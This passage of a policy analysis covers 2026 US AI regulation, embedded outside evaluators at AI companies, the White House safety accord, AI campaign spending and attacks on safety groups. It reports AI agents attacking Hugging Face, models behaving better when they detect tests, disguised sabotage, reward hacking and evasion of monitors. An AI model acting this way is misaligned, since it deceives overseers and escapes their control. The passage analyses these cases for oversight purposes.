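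The test has advantages. It is less strict than the 2023 pause letter's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which no frontier model could meet. It also takes account of the accelerationists' strongest argument by counting the lives that AI might save. Drug regulators similarly approve medicines with dangerous side effects when the benefits are large enough.

But a patient who takes a dangerous medicine usually gets the benefit as well, and has agreed to the risk. With a frontier model, much of the benefit may go to the company and its customers, while people who never use the model could die. The test also allows more danger as models become more useful. Models may well get better at designing vaccines and plagues at the same time, and a large enough benefit could justify a risk that most people would refuse.

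Another problem is that the test compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so it requires no further precautions once the benefits are larger. In the example, the $50 billion model would pass even if a $1 million safeguard could halve the risk and prevent 500 expected deaths. The department's minimum rules for safety frameworks might require such a safeguard, but the definition does not. Congress could easily fix this by adding a duty to take any precaution whose benefits clearly exceed its cost.

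Safety and consumer groups want the government to set binding standards itself, instead of letting companies write the frameworks and letting IVOs choose the methods. King replies that standards written into law would soon be out of date. He is probably right about detailed technical tests, but Congress could set the level of acceptable risk and leave the choice of tests to experts.

Developers have reason to dislike the test too. An IVO can lose its licence for approving a dangerous model but loses much less for holding back a useful one, so it may lean towards caution. Its client would then have to accept an expensive recommendation or be publicly reported as having inadequate precautions, based on numbers that nobody can verify. Other opponents object to heavy regulation in general. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian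 Cato Institute, calls for light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, wanted companies to work out how to regulate themselves first, and Congress could then write some of their rules into law.

### Stalled talks and a blocked bill in the Senate

Cruz joined John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, in working on a separate bill. Thune and Klobuchar had written an earlier AI bill together. On 10 September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the new bill might appear within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far it should go.

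The ideas under discussion were in some ways stronger than the FRONTIER Act. Negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and give the government the power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up the bill until after the November election.

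On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI Safety Board bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. That procedure skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and Warner said he would keep trying (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection stopped the bill that day but doesn't show how many senators would have voted for it. Unanimous consent is mostly used for bills that nobody opposes, and Warner can hardly have expected a major AI law to pass that way two days before the Senate left for the campaign.

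Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of other pending bills in the two chambers, including some meant to help the industry grow. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Roll Call reported in September that no bill had enough support to move.

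By early December Congress had passed none of them, and the only national promise of outside audits was a voluntary one that six companies had made to the White House. Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could lead to a federal standard but won't end the differences among state laws.

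The sponsors are already changing the bill. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. This would address safety advocates' main complaint, but it would take away much of what companies stood to gain, since they might again face a different audit in each state. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective, and it is hard to say, for example, whether a strict yearly audit protects people better than a more lenient one every six months.

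Londono points out that Trump opposes restrictions on AI companies and can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats will need many Republican votes or a bill Trump is willing to sign.

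## The companies agree to admit outside evaluators, July to December 2026

While AI safety bills stalled in Congress, AI companies began offering to admit outside evaluators. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised evaluators access similar to that of their own employees. By the end of the month, six companies had signed an accord with the White House that called for outside audits, and in December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year. No law requires these measures, so the companies still set most of the terms.

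### From disclosure to compulsory testing

Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make developers disclose what they do, such as California's SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Dario Amodei explained why he now wanted more than disclosure. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. By mid-2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here", and his main example was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

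He wanted the government to treat frontier models roughly as it treats aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above some threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

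This would give officials more power over ordinary releases than the FRONTIER Act, which would let them restrict a model only when a catastrophe is imminent. It is close to the licensing that Jeremy Howard warned about in 2023, because whoever approves the models also decides who may compete. Amodei wanted to confine the power to the four dangers and protect it from political favouritism. Those limits address part of Howard's worry but don't help developers of open models, which might never pass.

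In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about making it possible to slow, or "pace", AI development. The same month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI. Both ideas need outside evaluators. A company that agrees to slow down will want proof that its competitors have too, and a standard achieves little if outsiders can't check whether companies meet it.

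### Amodei's offer of 12 September

Amodei took up the idea of pacing on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misguided swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

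His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where such agreements are legally difficult.
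3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Outside evaluators would work inside the company permanently, see what its own risk-assessment teams see, and publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

Amodei did not want a halt. He wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about oversight, because people could have used the extra time to train auditors and write standards, both of which were still in short supply in 2026.

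Other company heads responded quickly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, while Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, expressed more general support. Hassabis also publicly supported the idea.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, and Amodei himself wrote that pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

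The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't fit all of Amodei's plan. He called on governments to make other companies admit evaluators, and his June proposal would have let officials block Anthropic's own models. Karpf's objection is much stronger against an arrangement that stays voluntary.

### What an embedded evaluator can see

Most outside evaluators had tested models by sending them questions over the internet. Charnock and colleagues point out that this reveals little about a company's internal use of its models, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

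A company's monitoring of its own AI agents is a good example of what an outsider can't test with only a chat window. An evaluator inside the company can check whether the monitors cover the agents' most important actions, try out harmful behaviour to see whether a monitor flags it, and find out whether anyone reads the flag and acts on it. The evaluator can also examine what the agents have permission to do and whether they can get round the restrictions.

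METR tried this first in March 2026, when one member of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. The attempt uncovered several weaknesses the company had not known about, which suggests that even a small team could be useful.

Charnock and colleagues also take seriously the companies' worries that someone who works on the premises will come across trade secrets by accident and may find things that lead to a lawsuit. They suggest that companies supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they can take off the premises, and make them wait before joining a competitor. But an evaluator who can go only where a supervisor allows may miss problems nobody expected.

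They want evaluators to work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company would make a senior employee accountable for its response and publish a plan for acting on the recommendations. Serious problems that it failed to fix would go to its board or a similar body, and to the government if nothing else worked. These steps would give bad findings more effect than publication alone, though the company would still decide what to do about most of them.

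### The evaluators' five conditions

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind the AEF-1 standard, published an open letter welcoming the companies' promises and setting five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier companies do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
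2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can describe their methods and the terms of their access, talk directly to the company's board, and publish their findings and evidence after a limited redaction process.
4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding would survive such findings.
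5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Joy Buolamwini, who became known for her research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. The signatories evidently agree on what a fair inspection looks like, even though they disagree about which dangers matter most. Some of them run evaluation organisations that would get more work if companies accepted the letter, which may have influenced how much access they asked for.

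Amodei's offer closely matches the letter on access. The other terms became clearer on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic offered less on redaction than the forum wanted. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto METR's conclusions. This was an improvement, because Anthropic could have blocked all of METR's review of its August risk report. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company could still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

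The forum would allow redactions only to protect critical intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and would put a time limit on the process. Under the looser rule for METR's November study, Anthropic could cut anything that was not already public. The forum's terms might have permitted many of the same cuts, since knowing how to speed up AI research is valuable intellectual property, but Anthropic would have had to give one of the permitted reasons for each cut.

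Anthropic's rules on money seem close to the forum's, since its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Accenture is a strange choice under the forum's first condition, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help large businesses adopt Claude. That looks like the kind of other business the forum wanted to exclude. The income may matter little to a company of Accenture's size, but Arthur Andersen was also large when its consulting work for Enron raised doubts about its independence as Enron's auditor.

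The strongest demands in the forum's letter concern retaliation, which Amodei's three-step outline does not mention. The forum asks for protection from vindictive lawsuits and for funding that would continue after a harsh report. METR already gets similar funding from donors, but a smaller evaluator might depend on one large contract. A company could also retaliate by letting an agreement expire, and the evaluator could not easily prove the motive.

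### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump gathered technology executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had welcomed embedded evaluators two weeks earlier. On the same day one senator blocked Mark Warner's AI safety bill.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection that the accord calls for. The company first puts technical controls on its models. Its own staff then monitor the models' safety, an outsider audits the company, and independent board members review whether it is keeping its promises. Each layer could catch a failure that the previous one missed, provided that the people involved don't all rely on the same information from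 the same managers.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The comparison is misleading, because courts can enforce a constitution. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and it contains no penalties. A company would break no law by ignoring it, though it might annoy the president and worry its customers.

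Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as complete, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with both views because it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

The accord's one clear advantage over legislation was speed. Illinois will not require companies to start hiring auditors until 2028, and a federal law might take longer. But AI companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary promises to governments, as the British institute found after the Bletchley summit. The accord could also delay laws that would make companies keep their word, if legislators conclude that it has solved the problem.

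### OpenAI's narrower programme

After the summer's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a broader programme of embedded assessments in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The terms vary. A team from Transluce would work at OpenAI for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They would examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Apollo Research would send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would look for signs that models try to undermine human control, including in OpenAI's everyday use of them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo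 could publicly describe the limits of its access.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of what Altman had promised. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Apollo's team would have "scoped rules of access", and both Apollo and Transluce would leave after a fixed period. An evaluator with six weeks can assess a set of tests fairly well, but won't be there when the company trains its next model.

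In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased with the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. He thought the programme plausibly met the White House accord but not Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not the pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge. OpenAI may instead be starting small, since embedding on this scale was new to the company and it called the programme a first phase. Whether Apollo and the others are still there next summer will be better evidence of OpenAI's commitment than the announcement.

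### The December timetable

The September accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the government's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies. SpaceX is on the list because it now owns xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
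|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for putting technical controls on its models |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is complying |

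As Stan points out, the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, get its first report in 2028, and still have met the deadline. The last promise is even weaker, because a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has arguably kept it.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need internal standards for the auditor to check. This could turn out well if the auditor helps make the standards precise enough to test. It could also repeat Arthur Andersen's mistake, since an auditor who helps write the standards later has to judge them.

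The timetable doesn't specify what counts as an audit. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An evaluator might test one model for one danger, while an auditor would check whether the company follows its rules. If either is enough, Anthropic and OpenAI may already have met the December deadline without hiring anyone new. The promise would then matter most at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

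The timetable settles little when judged by the five questions that apply to any outside check. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what a company can agree to voluntarily.

| | Auditor under the December timetable | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | Not specified, but presumably the company | METR's donors, with free use of Anthropic's models |
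| What may the checker see? | Not specified | Much of what the company's own risk teams see |
| May the checker publish? | Not specified | Yes, apart from what Anthropic redacts |
| What follows from a bad finding? | A board committee may discuss it | The public learns of it |

A company could therefore meet the deadline by paying a firm of its choice to read a few documents and report privately to its managers, or by admitting a demanding evaluator and publishing everything it safely can. Both would count as success under the White House statement. Publishing the contracts would let outsiders see which of these a company had chosen, without revealing any secrets about the models.

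A company that breaks the promise might still face some legal consequences. California is suing OpenAI partly over public assurances that the state says were false. A company that falsely claimed to have commissioned an audit could face a similar suit, though one that commissioned a weak audit probably would not.

### Evaluators who grow close to their hosts

People who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see things the way the staff do, whatever the company's motives for admitting them. Gyges, who doubts that METR can check Anthropic, wrote that the proposal was suspicious enough to look like "an attempt to evade oversight". There is little evidence for that motive, and Anthropic has accepted findings from METR that embarrassed it.

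Amodei's own comparison with bank supervisors supports it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised the largest banks. He found its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks. The supervisors were public officials with legal powers and government salaries, which METR's staff don't have.

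Keeping evaluators outside the building would make them less likely to grow too friendly with the company, but they would miss most of what goes on inside. The forum's second condition is a better answer because it lets several organisations work at the same company and disagree in public, so one that has become too friendly risks embarrassment when another reports what it left out. Evaluators could also rotate their staff and impose waiting periods before anyone takes a job with the host, which OpenAI's published protocols cover in a section on "cool off periods". Both measures are hard to sustain while so few people can do the work, and each rotation replaces someone who knows the company's systems with someone who doesn't.

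### Models that notice a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Transluce and Apollo Research have both studied this. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. The same collaboration found that during reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good results, the model can increasingly favour what the software seems to reward over what users ask for.

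Suppose a model sabotages one in 100 of its real tasks but only one in 1,000 when it recognises a test. An evaluator who notices every instance of sabotage would have about an 82% chance of finding none in 200 tests, but only a 13% chance of finding none in the records of 200 real tasks.

This is one of the best arguments for embedding evaluators, because only someone inside the company can read those records. A model has less reason to pretend during ordinary work, unless it assumes people are always watching. Apollo plans to look for subversion in OpenAI's internal use of its models and to examine whether people could detect it from the models' written reasoning.

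Embedding doesn't remove the difficulty completely. Sabotage may look like an honest mistake, and a company's agents produce far more records than a team of six can read. As in the Hugging Face investigation, other AI agents would have to do much of the reading. If they share the faults of the agents they are checking, the evaluators could miss the behaviour they came to find.

### Whether there is anything to audit yet

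Ajeya Cotra of METR made a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks talk of auditing and verifying puts "the cart before the horse", because the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove.

No test can check a claim that a model is unlikely to escape human control the way an accountant can check a claim that a company has $3 billion in the bank. Companies report how their models score on tests of alignment, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Nobody can predict with much confidence how dangerous models will be even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI might suddenly speed up progress. Cotra adds that no company has made public claims covering all the important questions about this risk.

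She wants outsiders to work more like scientists than auditors. They would think of ways things could go wrong, look for evidence inside the companies, and publish as much of it as possible. She gives three reasons for publishing:

- Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because it is legally and socially difficult for competitors to share the details privately.
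- Independent scientists could help to write standards. They have as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone, but less to gain from going fast.
- Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

The last reason is a good reply to the worry about closeness, since a biased evaluator can slant a verdict more easily than a published set of evidence. It also shows how much redaction matters. Cotra wrote that an attentive reader of METR's report on Hugging Face could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Readers of METR's November study of Anthropic could not, because the company removed most of the best evidence from it. When METR's team arrived at Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access (EconoTimes).

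Cotra is probably right that nobody can yet audit a claim that a frontier model is safe. But companies also make plainer claims that an auditor can check now, such as that they tested a model before release, that monitors watch their agents, or that a certain safeguard was switched on. Some of these claims have turned out to be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's test agents, for instance, were supposed to be isolated from one another before they attacked Hugging Face. An auditor could have examined that isolation without a theory of how AI might take over the world.

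The two kinds of work also help each other, because an investigation that finds a new way for agents to avoid monitoring gives the next auditor something specific to check. A company might, however, advertise a modest audit of its paperwork as proof that its models are safe. Cotra's argument is a good reason to distrust that claim, but a much weaker one for delaying the audit.

### Putting the offer into law

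By November Amodei wanted to make the voluntary steps compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a wider effort to pace the frontier, and "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over all the work of improving itself. He said Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

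He based this partly on a theory of competition he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, he argued, it attracts employees and customers who care about it, and other companies copy the practice to compete. Altman's promise in September to admit evaluators, made on the same day as Amodei's, fits this theory quite well. The events of November fit it less well, because OpenAI had already received much of the credit for a promise it then carried out only in part, and the employees and customers who were supposed to reward good practice would have had to read the terms closely to notice.

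A legal duty would make such a retreat harder, and a company could no longer end outside evaluation after an embarrassing report. It could still replace its evaluators with more lenient ones, unless the law also had someone else choose them.

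## Campaign money and attacks on AI-safety groups, 2025 to 2026

Any law requiring AI companies to admit outside evaluators has to pass a legislature. Groups for and against stronger AI regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 congressional elections. Some opponents of regulation also attacked AI-safety groups. OpenAI had already subpoenaed nonprofits that criticised it, and in September 2026 Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name.

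### Leading the Future

Most of the campaign money passed through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but each side also has an affiliated nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a promised $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates of both parties, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its first official filing, the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attributed equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and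 his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest.

Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026. By December the network had reported raising $80.8 million and spending $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Three households had therefore supplied about 93% of the money it reported raising.

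The network has claimed much more, announcing in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, may account for some of the difference, but outsiders can't check because it doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

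### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent almost all of its negative advertising money, about $8.2 million, against Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI developers. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan.

Bores's supporters spent even more. A super PAC in the Public First network, which favours stronger regulation, put $13.2 million behind him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he said in his victory speech that he would take his cues from neither side.

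Leading the Future spent money to keep Bores, a prominent critic, out of Congress. He lost, but the winner, Lasher, had promised much the same regulation. There is little reason to think the group's money decided the race, since Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. The campaign may have been meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is a warning to legislators not to push for AI rules without the industry's input. Legislators could also draw the opposite lesson, since writing an AI law had brought Bores $19 million in outside support.

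### Public First and Innovation Council Action

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First's party committees. Anthropic gave the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts support education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

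That condition is weaker than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's staff have also given about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. This includes $1 million from Dario Amodei and $400,000 from Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after publicly resigning from OpenAI.

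Innovation Council Action was supposed to be as large as either network. In March, *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* (Macias, 2026) described it as closely aligned with the president and endorsed by his adviser David Sacks. Three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group. One of its officers had filed to dissolve it, then cancelled the request 11 minutes later. Its promotional video had 15 views. The group said reports about its spending plans were still accurate.

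By November there was still no sign of the money. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that two of the group's three directors were senior executives at Craft Ventures, which Sacks founded. The firm said it was not a donor and that its employees could sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Innovation Council Action |
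|---|---|---|---|
| Position on AI rules | Light, national, overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards | Deregulation |
| Known money | $80.8 million by December 2026 | $12.9 million to its super PACs by late October, plus Anthropic's $40 million to the parent | None |
| Spending on candidates | $37.6 million | $23.3 million | No record found |
| Main named donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic and its staff | None |

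The tracker's figure for Public First's income must be incomplete, since its super PACs can't have spent almost twice what they raised. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that one of these super PACs received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in a single reporting period. Public First Action doesn't have to disclose where that money came from.

### The November elections

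AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. They mostly avoided the close races in November. Days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in such a race. The network spent about $5.2 million on her, including in her primary. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

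Public First had mixed results. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the group spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November in a district redrawn to favour his party. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a sitting Republican, who lost.

These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. Democrats won both chambers, so many Republicans would probably have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. The advertisements also often appealed to party loyalty. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One AI-funded advertisement praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior"; neither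 slogan concerns audits or state AI laws.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) connects some of the Democratic victories to anger over AI data centres. Local votes held the same day are better evidence of that anger. According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people object to data centres for many reasons, such as noise and electricity bills, that are unrelated to whether a model might escape human control.

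The money may still matter in Congress. White describes a strategy of giving relatively small sums to near-certain winners, which buys or rewards their loyalty and makes the donors look successful. A representative in a safe seat who received $1 million from Leading the Future may listen to the network when the FRONTIER Act or its successor comes to a vote. The network also finished the election with just over $20 million left, though Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

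### OpenAI's subpoenas

A year before those elections, OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. OpenAI's lawyers used the case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits, most of which had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence that can be sent to people or groups outside the case.

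Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home that August. Encode was then campaigning for California's SB 53. By Calvin's account, OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices, former employees and members of the public his group had spoken to about its restructuring.

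OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with Musk, who owns a competing AI company. Encode and The Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them. Johnston added that he would have been happy to answer that question.

OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was funding its critics. He ran a competitor, was suing OpenAI, and had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups subpoenaed. But OpenAI could have learned this from a list of donors, and Calvin's messages to legislators about SB 53 had little to do with it. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great". Even a subpoena that yields nothing can be expensive for a small nonprofit, which has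 to pay a lawyer to answer it.

### From Sacks's charge to the "hoax" post

In the same month, Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought was harming start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main duties.

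The attacks became much more common after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". A Pentagon account called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared the post. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Gold (2026) also found in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

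Effective altruism is easy to attack because many of its members work at the leading AI companies and, in a survey Forlini cites, 70% of them leaned left. The administration also has real policy concerns, namely that regulation would help China catch up and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. But OpenAI itself acknowledges that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the politics of effective altruists have no bearing on whether that happened.

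METR also came under attack, probably because Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed it as an embedded evaluator. METR depends on companies for access and on donors who share many of its worries, so some criticism of it is well founded. But calling it part of a "doomer" network doesn't show whether its findings are right.

### The analysis of 10,000 tweets

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out where the September attacks came from. He has an obvious interest in the answer, since he leads The Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed. The Midas Project also publishes Model Republic, where his analysis appeared.

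He searched for keywords with the help of AI tools, collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack. Some tweets called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

All nine had long existed and rose sharply right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the industry or the White House, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Andreessen Horowitz. Other frequent posters had no known industry ties, and a few were left-wing critics who see talk of danger as company hype.

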